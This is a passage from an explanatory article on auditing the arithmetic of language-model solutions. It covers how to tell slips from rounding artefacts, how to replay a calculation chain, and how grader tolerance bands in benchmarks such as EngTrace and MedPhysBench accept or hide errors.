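The difference between the correct and written values helps tell the first and third rows apart. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, counted in units of the last digit. Here 2,487.8 − 2,478.8 = 9.0, which is 90 tenths. A single carry error changes the number by a power of ten, which is never a multiple of nine. A difference that isn't a multiple of nine therefore rules out a swap, but one that is doesn't prove a swap, since about one in nine unrelated differences are also multiples of nine.

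A miscopied input is the easiest of these slips to miss because the line is correct when recomputed from its own numbers. Sometimes the printed inputs are right, but the result matches a slightly different input. If a solution prints 8.314 × 298.15 = 2,404.0, replacing 298.15 with 289.15 gives the printed result, which suggests that the model swapped two digits of the temperature before multiplying. A missing digit before the decimal point usually makes the number about ten times too small, so it can look like a unit mistake.

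Thousands of classified answers support the first two rows. The evidence for swapped and missing digits comes from individual cases, so the relative frequency of these errors is unknown.

### Asking the model to look again

A model asked to find its own slips can miss them even when it is able to do the sum. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a reason for this in *The Validation Gap*. They studied four small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, its mathematical version, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini). Each model had to judge whether a short solution that added two one-digit numbers was valid.

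When an arithmetic error appeared in only one place, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", the four models' average accuracy at detecting it ranged from 59% to 99%. When the solution repeated the error and gave Jane 16 apples, all four had serious difficulty detecting it, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was only 12%. Yet every model could produce the correct sum every time.

To find out why, the researchers traced which internal components influenced the verdict. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In the middle layers, they found *consistency heads*, their name for components that respond when the digits of two printed numbers match. The correct sum appeared only in later layers, too late for this comparison to use it. When the researchers copied internal values from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's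 accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

Errors inherited from an earlier slip agree with it, and these small models were checking for agreement. An auditor is therefore likely to find more errors by asking a model to recalculate each result than by asking it whether the solution looks right.

The experiment tested models from 2024 on trivial sums, and they had to give a verdict without reasoning first. A model that reasons in writing can redo the sum, and the result then re-enters the first layer as text, much as in the researchers' repair. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also reports that small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task.

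*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) used a program, rather than the model, to check each equation as the model wrote it. The program evaluated both sides, and if the two values differed, it deleted whatever came after the equation and inserted a note giving both values. The model then continued from there. On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The gains are modest partly because many errors never appear as a checkable equation, and the program can't detect a misread question or a false premise.

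### How often slips still happen

Language models now rarely make slips in isolated calculations because they reason before answering. Mohsenvand (*Sketchpad*, 2026) gave current models 220 problems in October 2026, with reasoning set to high and no code interpreter. The table shows how many answers were exact.

| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 and 1,000 digits (40) | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers (120) |
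|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 37 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 36 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 27 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 20 | 120 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 107 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 93 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 4 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 99 |

The top three made no errors on the 180 problems in the first and third columns, whose numbers already go far beyond those in an ordinary scientific answer. A perfect score on that many problems is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%. Most of the open models' failures were answers cut off when the model used up its allowance of text, not arithmetic slips. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, as 46 of its 64 failures were complete but wrong answers. GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors were also in complete answers, which looked just like its correct ones.

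The improvement since *AI-rithmetic* reflects newer models as well as more reasoning, though the gains on EngTrace show that turning on reasoning can help a lot by itself. Reasoning doesn't help every model, however. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 of Mohsenvand's problems without reasoning and only 3 with it, because it reached its output limit on all the others. A model that reasons by default can still make calculation errors in a longer derivation, as Claude Sonnet 5 did on EngTrace.

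Code execution also makes slips rarer. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with an interpreter was far more accurate than the models without one, though it still made some errors because it didn't use the interpreter or miscopied the output. Correcting a slip doesn't always fix the final answer. Abdollahi and colleagues took 439 failures caused by computation errors, gave the models the correct intermediate result and asked them to continue. The models still got 181 answers wrong, because some did not use the value properly and others made a new mistake later.

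## Rounding artefacts and how to recognise them

The model-style solution to the rate-constant problem gives a k that is 4.4% too low, even though its formula is right and its four calculations all check out when redone. Rounding is therefore the most likely cause. Almost every worked solution contains some rounding, so an auditor has to show that it was large enough to produce the whole error.

### Two tests for one line

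The *strict test* of a displayed calculation f(a, b) = c treats the printed inputs a and b as exact. The auditor computes f(a, b) and accepts c if it differs from the computed value by no more than half a unit in the last digit of c.

The *interval test* allows for rounded inputs. The true value of each input may differ from the stated value by up to half a unit in the last digit, and the auditor checks whether any combination of possible values gives a result that rounds to c. For positive numbers, this usually takes two calculations. For a product, the auditor multiplies the smallest possible values, then the largest. For a quotient, the auditor divides the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator, then the largest numerator by the smallest denominator.

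Suppose a solver divides 7 by 3, prints 2.33, then multiplies by 3 and prints 7.00. A reader who multiplies 2.33 by 3 gets 6.99. The solver's answer is correct because it kept the unrounded 7/3, but the line fails the strict test.

| Printed line | Recomputed | Strict test | Reachable range | Interval test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 × 3 = 6.99 | 6.99 | Pass | 6.975 to 7.005 | Pass | None needed |
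| 2.33 × 3 = 7.00 | 6.99 | Fail | 6.975 to 7.005 | Pass | The solver carried 7/3 unrounded |
| 2.33 × 3 = 7.02 | 6.99 | Fail | 6.975 to 7.005 | Fail | Slip |
| 8.314 × 298.15 = 2,487.8 | 2,478.8 | Fail | 2,478.6 to 2,479.0 | Fail | Slip |

The exponent in the "full precision" column of the rate-constant problem is a harmless mismatch of the same kind. It fails the strict test but passes the interval test.

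Exact numbers have to stay fixed in the interval test. The 3 above is a count, so it is exact. If it could range from 2.5 to 3.5, any result from about 5.8 to 8.2 would pass and the test would be useless. The 1,000 that converts kilojoules to joules is also exact.

Researchers used the interval test on human work long before language models. *Willingness to Share Research Data*, a 2011 study of psychology papers, considers a report of t(15) = 2.3 and p = 0.034. The t value compares the size of an effect with the noise in the data, and p is the probability of a t at least that extreme if there were no effect. Recomputing p from exactly 2.3 gives 0.036. But 2.3 may have been rounded from anything between 2.25 and 2.35, which puts p between 0.033 and 0.040, so the study did not count 0.034 as an error.

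Errors are common in published work, even after allowing for rounding. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used a program called statcheck to check more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that did not match the statistics reported with it.

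A pass on the interval test is weaker evidence than a failure. *BootLoops* (2026), which describes a toolkit for exact scientific calculation, explains why using *ball arithmetic*, a method that stores each number as a midpoint with a radius. Every operation returns a ball wide enough to contain the exact result. If two balls do not overlap, the numbers differ, but if they overlap, the numbers may be equal or slightly different. Likewise, a solver who made an arithmetic slip and printed 2.33 × 3 = 6.98 would pass the interval test.

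It therefore makes sense to run the strict test first and use the interval test only on lines that fail. If a line then passes, the auditor can look earlier in the solution for the unrounded value. Finding 7 / 3 there, and getting exactly 7.00 from it, is much better evidence of rounding than passing the interval test alone.

### How a small rounding grows

The interval test takes amplification into account automatically, but it helps to be able to estimate the effect without computing both ends. If the inputs are off by at most δa and δb, then to first order

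error in f ≤ |∂f/∂a| × δa + |∂f/∂b| × δb

where ∂f/∂a is the rate at which f changes when a changes and b stays fixed. For 2.33 × 3 that rate is 3, and 3 × 0.005 = 0.015, which is the distance from 6.99 to either end of the range in the table.

Relative errors are often more convenient. The *condition number* of a function f at x is

κ = |x f′(x) / f(x)|

and the relative error of the result is approximately κ times the relative error of the input. *Error Propagation and Roundoff Error*, a set of university lecture notes, also calls it the magnification factor. For f(x) = exp(−x), the derivative is −exp(−x), so the exponentials cancel and κ = x. At an exponent of 30.3, a relative error in the exponent becomes about thirty times larger in the result.

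| Operation | Condition number | Printed x | Largest rounding error in x | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1/2 | 2.33 | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| 3x | 1 | 2.33 | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| x² | 2 | 2.33 | 0.21% | 0.43% |
| exp(−x) | x | 30.3 | 0.17% | 5% |
| 10^(−x) | 2.303x | 7.4 | 0.68% | 12% |
| x − 298.2 | x / \|x − 298.2\| | 298.4 | 0.017% | 25% |

The fifth row converts a pH of 7.4 into a hydrogen ion concentration. The result is precise to barely one significant figure, although a pH with one decimal looks like a two-figure number.

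These first-order estimates become less accurate as errors grow. In the earlier chain with swapped digits, RT was 0.36% too large. Multiplying that error by 30.3 predicts that k will be 11% too high, but it was nearly 12% too high.

The last row of the table is an example of *cancellation*, the loss of accuracy from subtracting nearly equal numbers. Suppose a thermometer reads 298.16 K before a reaction and 298.43 K after it, a rise of 0.27 K. A solver who first rounds both readings to one decimal gets 298.4 − 298.2 = 0.2 K. Rounding changed each reading by less than 0.014%, but the rise is now 26% too small, and so is any heat calculated from it. The subtraction is correct, but it removes the leading digits that the two readings share and leaves mostly the digits that rounding changed.

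Language models have trouble recognising cancellation, the loss of precision that can occur when one number is subtracted from another of nearly equal value. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026) tested models on errors in floating-point arithmetic, the limited-precision arithmetic that computers use. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was 0.62 for cancellation and 0.83 for division by zero. Larger models, newer models and models trained to reason did better on the subtle errors. An auditor who asks a model to look for rounding problems should therefore check the subtractions separately.

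### Replaying the rate constant

The model-style solution contains no slip, because every line passes the strict test. The product 8.314 × 298 is 2,477.57, which rounds to the printed 2,477.6. The quotient 75,000 / 2,477.6 is 30.27, which rounds to 30.3. The exponential is 0.6932, printed as 0.693, and 0.693 / 0.693 is 1.00.

To find where the 4.4% comes from, the auditor has to recompute the whole chain. In a *replay*, the auditor starts from the full-precision calculation, adopts the solution's choices one at a time, and records how much each one changes the result.

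| Choice adopted, on top of those above | Exponent | k per second | Change in k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full precision) | 30.2547 | 0.7254 | |
| R = 8.314 | 30.2563 | 0.7242 | −0.17% |
| T = 298 K | 30.2716 | 0.7132 | −1.51% |
| RT rounded to 2,477.6 | 30.2712 | 0.7135 | +0.03% |
| Exponent rounded to 30.3 | 30.3 | 0.6932 | −2.84% |
| k rounded to 0.693 | 30.3 | 0.693 | −0.03% |

The shortened values of R and T lower k by about 1.7%, and rounding the exponent lowers it by about a further 2.8%. Together they account for the 4.4%. The replay ends at exactly the printed value, with nothing left over, which is what qualifies the gap as a rounding artefact. Had it ended at 0.71 instead, some other error would still be hidden in the solution. (In a field that accepts 298 K as its reference temperature, the 1.5% from that choice would be a convention difference.)

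The sizes of the two large steps follow from the condition number, which is about 30. Dropping 0.15 K changes the temperature by 0.05%, and so changes the result by about 1.5%. Rounding 30.27 to 30.3 changes the exponent by a little under 0.1%, and so changes the result by a little under 3%.

The order of a replay affects how much of the gap the auditor attributes to each rounding choice. Suppose the auditor starts from the model's solution and repairs it. Restoring the full values of R and T first changes the exponent to 30.2547, but that still rounds to 30.3, so k stays at 0.693. Restoring the digits of the exponent first reduces the gap to 1.6%, and a more precise temperature helps only after that. It is worth replaying a chain in both directions before recommending which number to fix.

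The exponent is the first thing to fix here. An error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the result by about 1%, however large the exponent is, so its decimal places matter more than its significant figures. An exponent rounded to 30.3 could be anything from 30.25 to 30.35, which puts k anywhere from 0.659 to 0.729. Getting k right to three figures takes three decimal places in the exponent. The earlier calculation with R = 8.314, T = 298.15 K and an exponent of 30.257 gave k = 0.724, within 0.2% of the full-precision value.

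That wide range also weakens the interval test, which can rule out only large slips after a step that amplifies errors this much. If the solver had slipped on the last step and printed exp(−30.3) × 10¹³ = 0.683, the line would fail the strict test but still pass the interval test, because 0.683 lies between 0.659 and 0.729.

Carson, Ma and Shao (2026), in *A framework for trackable and modular rounding error analysis*, apply a similar idea to proofs about computer algorithms. They keep each rounding error attached to the operation that produced it, through to the final result. Two algorithms can have similar total errors that come from different operations, so a single overall bound may not show which operation needs repair. Replaying a single solution also shows which operations produced its rounding errors, and it needs only a spreadsheet.

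### When rounding cannot explain the gap

A gap of 4.4% would mean something quite different in a plain product. Heating 2.14 kg of water by 12.6 K, at 4.18 kJ per kilogram and kelvin, takes

2.14 × 4.18 × 12.6 = 113 kJ

Suppose a solution gives 108 kJ, about 4.4% too low. Varying all three inputs by up to half a unit in their last digits gives results between 111.9 and 113.6 kJ. Rounding the inputs therefore can't explain 108, so the line contains a slip.

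The same conclusion holds for any three numbers with three significant figures. Carson and colleagues use the standard model of rounding, in which each rounding multiplies a value by (1 + δ), with δ no larger than a fixed limit, which is 0.5% for three significant figures. Three rounded inputs and a rounded result give at most four such factors, and 1.005⁴ is 1.020, so the total error cannot exceed about 2%. Rounding the intermediate product as well raises the maximum total error to 2.5%. Reaching 4.4% would take about nine roundings, all in the same direction and each with the largest possible error.

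So an auditor has to compare a discrepancy with the rounding error that the particular calculation can produce, because its size alone does not identify its cause. An auditor who dismisses everything under 5% as rounding would accept the faulty 108 kJ, and one who treats everything over 1% as a mistake would search the rate-constant solution for a slip that isn't there.

### Checking displayed calculations by program

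Gull and colleagues automated a version of the strict test for EngTrace. Their program looks for chains of the form a = b = c, skips the parts that contain symbols and evaluates the numerical parts with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It flags a printed result that is not a correct rounding of the value recomputed from the printed inputs. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300 because the left side is 0.95263 to five decimals. It accepts 0.9526 as the result.

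When a line converts units, the program applies the conversion factor before comparing. It also never requires a result to be more precise than the inputs allow, which uses part of the interval test. It flagged none of the 6,875 calculations it could read in the benchmark's own reference solutions.

The researchers compared this rule with simpler ones on the 300 responses that engineers had labelled step by step. The table covers only responses with correct final answers.

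| Rule for accepting a line | Flags that were right | Incorrect steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed digits, as the program applies them | 82% | 43% |
| Displayed digits alone | 58% | 65% |
| Within 0.1% of the recomputed value | 35% | 11% |
| Within 1% of the recomputed value | 17% | 4% |

A fixed percentage tolerance can accept wrong values and reject correct roundings. Both percentage rules accept the wrong value 0.95300, because it is only 0.04% off, but reject 2 / 3 = 0.7, a correct rounding that is 5% away from the exact value. Slips in the working behind correct answers also tend to be small, since a large one would usually have made the answer wrong.

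In the main run, 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers had at least one flagged line, depending on the model. Much of that spread arises because some models show more arithmetic than others. The last column below gives the flag rate divided by the number of calculations the program could read per response. This ratio is only a rough guide, because an answer with several flagged lines counts once.

| Model | Correct answers with a flag | Calculations read per response | Flagged answers per 100 calculations |
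|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6% | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.8% | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning | 7.5% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.3% | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.7% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.2% | 10.2 | 2.3 |

Qwen3-235B has by far the highest flag rate per answer, but on this measure it is level with GPT-5.4 mini and below gpt-oss-20b. The gap between these three models and the two at the top of the table is large on both measures.

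Engineers reached a decision on 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 (90%) as slips. The confirmation rate was lowest for GLM-5.3-Flash, at 12 of 19.

Very few flags were like the 7/3 example. Among the 3,077 flags on correct answers, the researchers found 12 (0.4%) where the result matched a calculation from unrounded values earlier in the same response. The allowance for imprecise inputs probably removes most such cases before they become flags. In an audit with a similar program, a flagged line is therefore much more likely to be a slip than the result of a solver carrying extra digits.

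The absence of a flag is much less informative. Gull and colleagues also had a language model judge every step that the program did not flag. Together, the two checks found only 36% of the flawed steps that engineers had marked in correct answers. This is lower than the 43% for the program alone because the researchers measured the pair on flags from an earlier scoring of the same responses. The program can't test a calculation it can't read, and the judge added little. Only 7 of the 15 steps the judge flagged in correct answers were wrong.

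Language models are better at finding slips when someone points them to a single suspect step. The researchers changed one digit in an intermediate value in each of 60 clean solutions and showed the altered step to four models. Three models caught 43 of the 60 slips and the fourth caught 52, and none flagged an error in the unaltered versions. Even the best model missed eight slips, while a calculator can catch all of them whenever the line shows its inputs.

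### Rounding errors in the grading

A grader that is too strict about rounding can also mark a sound solution wrong. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested how far small models can be compressed, by storing their internal numbers with fewer bits, before they stop working. In some tasks, the model had to look up temperatures, convert them and give their average. The grader compared the answer with a reference value and made no allowance for rounding.

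In an early version, reference values such as 7.76 had awkward endings. A model that reasonably rounded an intermediate value to one decimal got a different last digit and was marked wrong. This happened in 14 of the 96 recorded arithmetic failures, enough to change the study's result. With corrected grading, performance collapsed when compression went from 3 bits to 2, rather than from 4 to 3 as it had first seemed.

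Prejzner solved the problem by choosing numbers for which rounding makes no difference. For example, 7.5 and 8.5 °C convert to exactly 45.5 and 47.3 °F, and their average is 46.4 °F. Prejzner then checked that each task accepted an exact solution, accepted one with a rounded intermediate value and rejected a wrong one. Anyone who writes an answer key can use the same three checks.

The share of errors attributed to rounding depends on how researchers define a rounding error. Wang and colleagues counted an error as one only when over- or under-rounding was the sole reason the answer fell outside the allowed range, which was ±0.05 for answers with one decimal place and ±0.005 for answers with two. They labelled arithmetic and unit-conversion errors separately.

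Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, attribute 34.7% of errors to precision or rounding, more than to any other cause. They tested the chat versions of five models available in October 2025 on 500 everyday calculation problems, and accuracy ranged from 45% to 63%. An answer counted as correct only if, after rounding, it matched every digit of the reference, so many small differences counted as errors, whatever their cause.

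The benchmark comes from Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators. Four of the paper's seven authors work there, and the company's calculators supplied the reference answers. The company also has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that language models should leave numerical work to dedicated calculation tools. These ties are a reason to look closely at the examples, though they don't make the results wrong.

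To illustrate a "unit or rounding error", the paper gives a force of 0.003839 N where the reference is 0.003827 N. The difference is 0.31%, or 12 units in the last digit. Rounding the final result can account for only half a unit, so any rounding responsible for the gap must have happened earlier. In a plain product, a single input rounded to three figures could be enough, since it can be off by up to 0.5%. If every input had four figures, at least six would need the largest possible rounding error, all in the same direction. A slightly different constant or a small slip could also produce the gap. The paper doesn't give the inputs for this example, so readers can't repeat the calculation to find the cause.

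Another example does include its inputs. A deposit of $50,000 earns 5% a year, compounded weekly, for 18 months. The balance is

50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)⁷⁸ = $53,892.27

DeepSeek V3.2 answered $53,890.45, which Herambourg and colleagues classified as a rounding issue. The weekly rate, 0.000961538…, is the obvious place to look, because raising the growth factor to the 78th power multiplies its relative error by 78, but shortening the rate in three ways doesn't reproduce the answer. Rounding it to seven decimals gives $53,892.10, and cutting it off after six gives $53,890.00. Rounding it to six gives $53,894.20, which is too high, whereas the model's answer is too low. The model may have rounded some other quantity, such as a logarithm, but the paper prints only the model's final balance, which an arithmetic slip would explain equally well.

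## How much disagreement with a reference value to allow

A grader with an answer key usually accepts an answer if its final number is close enough to the reference value, without checking why the two differ. The largest difference it accepts is its *tolerance*. The grader will fail sound answers because of rounding if the tolerance is too narrow, and pass answers that contain real mistakes if it is too wide.

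### Absolute and relative tolerance

An *absolute tolerance* a accepts an answer x when |x − g| ≤ a, where g is the reference value. A *relative tolerance* b accepts it when |x − g| ≤ b × |g|. The range of values a relative tolerance accepts is called a *tolerance band*. For example, a 1% band around 200 runs from 198 to 202.

An absolute tolerance works only if all the answers are of similar size. With a tolerance of 0.01, a grader would accept zero for the gravitational constant, which is about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units. The same grader would reject 2.998 × 10⁸ m/s for the speed of light, a correct rounding to four figures, because it differs from the exact value by 7,542 m/s.

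A relative tolerance adjusts to the size of the answer, but it can fail when the reference is zero or very large. If the reference is zero, the band has no width, and the grader rejects even an error of 10⁻¹⁵ from a computer's rounding. If the reference is a large whole number, the band can include neighbouring whole numbers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four programs that check mathematical answers, one of which had a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. This checker accepts an answer that is off by one if the reference g is at least 10,000, because 1/g is then at most 10⁻⁴. At 9,999 the relative error is 0.00010001, slightly over the limit.

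As this arithmetic implies, the checker rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a larger one. Its overall error rate of 16.0% therefore depends entirely on the share of large numbers in the test. A 1% tolerance would accept off-by-one answers for references of 100 or more, and a 5% tolerance would accept them for references of 20 or more.

How much disagreement to allow depends on what the number stands for. If 10,000 is a count of patients, 10,001 is wrong, but if it is an energy in joules per mole, the difference is negligible. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) uses a benchmark in which models write programs that analyse electricity grids. The benchmark requires an exact match for whole numbers and yes-or-no answers, and applies a mixed absolute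 and relative tolerance to decimals. One common mixed rule is |x − g| ≤ max(a, b × |g|), where x is the answer, g is the reference value, and the absolute tolerance a sets the limit when g is near zero.

The error that a percentage tolerance allows in a temperature depends on the scale too. A 1% band allows an error of 0.25 degrees around 25 °C but almost 3 degrees around 298.15 K, which is the same temperature. The larger error is enough to change k in the rate-constant problem by roughly 30%.

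### Deriving a band from the problems

Many benchmarks choose a round percentage as the tolerance. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, worked it out from the problems instead. The benchmark covers calculations that hospital physicists make in radiation therapy, imaging, nuclear medicine and radiation protection. Its problems come from ten programs, called generators, each of which produces problems at three levels of difficulty. A generator uses a random seed to choose the details of a case, rounds every input to the digits the model will see, and computes the reference answer from those rounded inputs.

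Grading is deterministic. A program reads the model's final number, converts its unit and checks whether it falls within the band, without a person or a language model judging the answer. Twelve models took the test in October 2026, without tools, and scored between 33.3% and 100% on the calculations. (Separate tasks asked them to check a colleague's work.)

According to Nusrat, none of the professional documents behind these calculations says how closely a hand calculation must match an exact reference. The procedure for setting the bands has six steps:

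1. Take 300 problems from one generator at one level.
2. Change every decimal input by a random amount of up to 0.05%, leaving whole numbers, tables and lists as they are.
3. Recompute the answer, do this 20 times, and keep the largest change for each problem.
4. Take the 99th percentile of the 300 results, the value that 99% of them do not exceed.
5. Add the largest error that rounding the final answer to the requested digits can cause.
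6. Choose the narrowest of five standard bands (0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%) that covers the sum.

Rounding a number to four significant figures changes it by at most 0.05%, since 1.000 can stand for anything between 0.9995 and 1.0005. The procedure therefore estimates how far rounding the inputs to four figures could move the answer. The table shows five of the ten generators, with the result of step 4 for the most sensitive level.

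| Calculation | Input changes | Final rounding | Sum | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of a treatment beam | 0.252% | 0.05% | 0.302% | 0.5% |
| Thickness of a treatment-room wall | 0.081% | 0.50% | 0.581% | 1% |
| Machine setting for a treatment | 0.310% | 0.50% | 0.810% | 1% |
| Dose near a small radioactive source | 0.168% | 0.50% | 0.668% | 1%, widened to 2% |
| Radioactive decay | 0.817% | 0.50% | 1.317% | 2% |

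The other five generators all have a 1% band. In most rows, rounding the final answer to three figures contributes more than the inputs do. The beam calibration has the narrowest band because its problems ask for four figures.

The decay problems are the most sensitive because some ask how long a sample takes to fall from one activity to another. That time is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two activities, and the logarithm is small when the ratio is close to 1. At a ratio of 1.2, an error of 0.1% in the ratio changes the time by 0.55%.

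Nusrat widened the band for the dose near a source by hand, because solvers must first calculate and round several distances, which step 2 does not simulate. In 10,000 problems, rounding the distances changed the dose by at most 1.0%, and the total stays within 2% after adding the other two contributions. For the other generators, the procedure assumes that solvers keep enough digits in their intermediate results, which Nusrat did not test.

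In the rate-constant problem, the solver rounds the exponent partway through the calculation. The decimal inputs are A and the activation energy. Changing the activation energy by 0.05% changes k by about 1.5%, and A adds another 0.05%. Rounding the answer to three figures adds 0.5%, for a total of about 2.1%. This is slightly too much for the 2% band, so the procedure would give k the next standard band, 5%. The model-style answer, which is 4.4% too low, would pass, but only because there is no standard band between 2% and 5%. More than half of its error came from rounding the exponent, which the 2.1% does not include.

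Another way to judge a tolerance is to measure how far correct and faulty solutions fall from the reference. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations on graphics processors, measures both. Recompiling every reference program so that it rounded nearly every operation differently changed the results by a median of 1.2% of the tolerance and at most 18%. Plausible bugs changed them by a median of about 1,600 times the tolerance. A gap that wide makes the exact tolerance unimportant, but hand calculations to three or four figures often have no such gap.

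### What a band hides

Nusrat measured how many mistakes a grader can miss when it checks only the final number. The generators come with a list of 97 named mistakes, such as using a distance where the formula needs its square. Many apply at more than one level, which makes 180 combinations of mistake and level. For each combination, Nusrat computed the wrong answers that the mistake gives on 500 random problems and counted how many the grader rejected.

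The share of wrong answers the grader rejected depended on the size of the mistake relative to the band. For 146 combinations, the median effect was at least twice the band, and the grader rejected between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers. For 26 combinations, the median effect was smaller than the band, and the grader rejected at most 48%. These figures don't measure how often models make each mistake.

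In the hardest beam calibrations, the grader never detected the omission of two corrections that the calibration protocol requires. One corrects for the slight change in a detector's reading when its voltage is reversed, and the other is a calibration factor for the instrument that measures the detector's charge. In one of the public problems, the readings at the two polarities are 15.202 and 15.270. Their average divided by the first reading gives a correction of 1.0022, and the instrument factor is 0.9984. Leaving out the polarity correction makes the dose 0.22% too low, and leaving out the instrument factor makes it 0.16% too high. Both errors are well inside the 0.5% band. Narrowing the band wouldn't solve the problem, because rounding alone can change these answers by about 0.3%.

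Larger mistakes can pass if they cancel each other out. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered 20 of the hardest calibration problems. It used a formula for a continuous beam in all 20, although the beam was pulsed, and it also underestimated a measure of beam quality in 14. Seven of its answers passed, and four of those contained both errors. Nusrat reconstructed the effect on a public problem. The wrong formula alone lowers the dose by 0.525%, just outside the band, and the wrong beam quality alone raises it by 0.75% to 0.98%. Together they leave an error of 0.22% to 0.45%, which the grader accepts.

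An answer can pass without any calculation if the correct results vary little between problems. Giving the same number for every problem would pass 29% of the hardest calibration problems. For every other generator and level, the best fixed answer passes at most 8%. A score on problems with similar results means little unless it is well above what guessing would achieve.

Matching the reference value also doesn't prove that a program did what the user asked. Wu and colleagues had engineers review programs whose output matched the reference. When models received selected documentation before writing the program and targeted help when it failed, the engineers confirmed that 88% of the matching programs had carried out the requested analysis. When models got ordinary error messages and repeated attempts instead, the figure was 66%.

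A wider tolerance hides more mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed 38 of its 600 calculations in MedPhysBench, and 21 of those answers were within 5% of the reference. A 5% tolerance would have raised its score from 93.7% to 97.2%. But half of the 38 failures came from one repeated mistake, a missing correction for the distance to the radiation source, which makes the machine setting 3.0% to 6.5% too high. In one public problem, this mistake gives a setting of 317.0 instead of 307.7. A 5% tolerance would accept that answer, even though the patient would receive 3% more radiation than prescribed.

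### The 4.4% gap under different rules

Gull and colleagues use a more elaborate rule for EngTrace. An answer x matches a target y if

|c × x − y| ≤ max(0.002 × |y|, min(c × u(x), 0.01 × |y|), u(y))

where u is the unit in the last digit, and c is a conversion factor from a fixed list, such as 1,000 for metres to millimetres. The grader therefore allows the largest of three differences: 0.2% of the target, one unit in the last digit of the answer (but never more than 1% of the target), or one unit in the last digit of the target.

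For the full-precision k of 0.7254, this rule accepts 0.73, which is 0.6% too high but correctly rounded to two figures. It rejects 0.7, which is correctly rounded to one figure, because it is off by more than 1%. The factor c lets a model answer in a different unit, but the formula can also accept an answer that is wrong by exactly one of the listed factors.

Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had an AI agent redo the analyses in 20 published cancer studies and compared its results with 2,190 claims in the papers. They counted a number as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published one, close if it was more than 5% but at most 10% away, and not reproduced otherwise.

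The table applies these rules to the model-style answer of k = 0.693.

| Rule | Values of k accepted | Verdict on 0.693 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ (one of Xin's checkers) | 0.7253 to 0.7255 | Wrong |
| EngTrace, for an answer with three figures | about 0.724 to 0.727 | Wrong |
| 1%, the most common band in MedPhysBench | 0.718 to 0.733 | Wrong |
| 5%, as in AtmosCoder-Bench | 0.689 to 0.762 | Correct |
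| Graded scheme of Liu and colleagues | 0.689 to 0.762, or "close" from 0.653 to 0.798 | Reproduced |

The verdict also depends on which number the question asks for. The same solution gives an exponent of 30.3, which is 0.15% above the full-precision value. If the question asked for the exponent, EngTrace's rule would accept this answer, even though the same rounding makes the model's k wrong. This is a good reason to set the tolerance from the sensitivity of the requested quantity, as Nusrat's procedure does, rather than use one percentage for everything.

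A wide tolerance makes more sense when the source data may have changed. The cancer registry behind the 20 studies has revised its records since the studies were published, so even a faithful repeat of an analysis can give slightly different numbers. A textbook problem has fixed inputs, so a 5% gap needs another explanation.

The choice of tolerance often matters less for totals than for individual answers. Liu and colleagues found that 77.4% of the claims were reproduced and only 3.5% were close, so doubling the tolerance would have changed few verdicts. The most common reason for failure was missing data. Gull and colleagues halved and doubled their tolerance and found that no two models whose scores differed significantly changed places in the ranking. For an auditor checking a single solution, the tolerance can still decide the verdict, because one answer can lie right at the edge.

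### Correct answers that graders reject

A reasonable tolerance doesn't help if the grader misreads the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic graders that developers use to train language models. Rule-based programs that check mathematical answers are almost always right when they accept an answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

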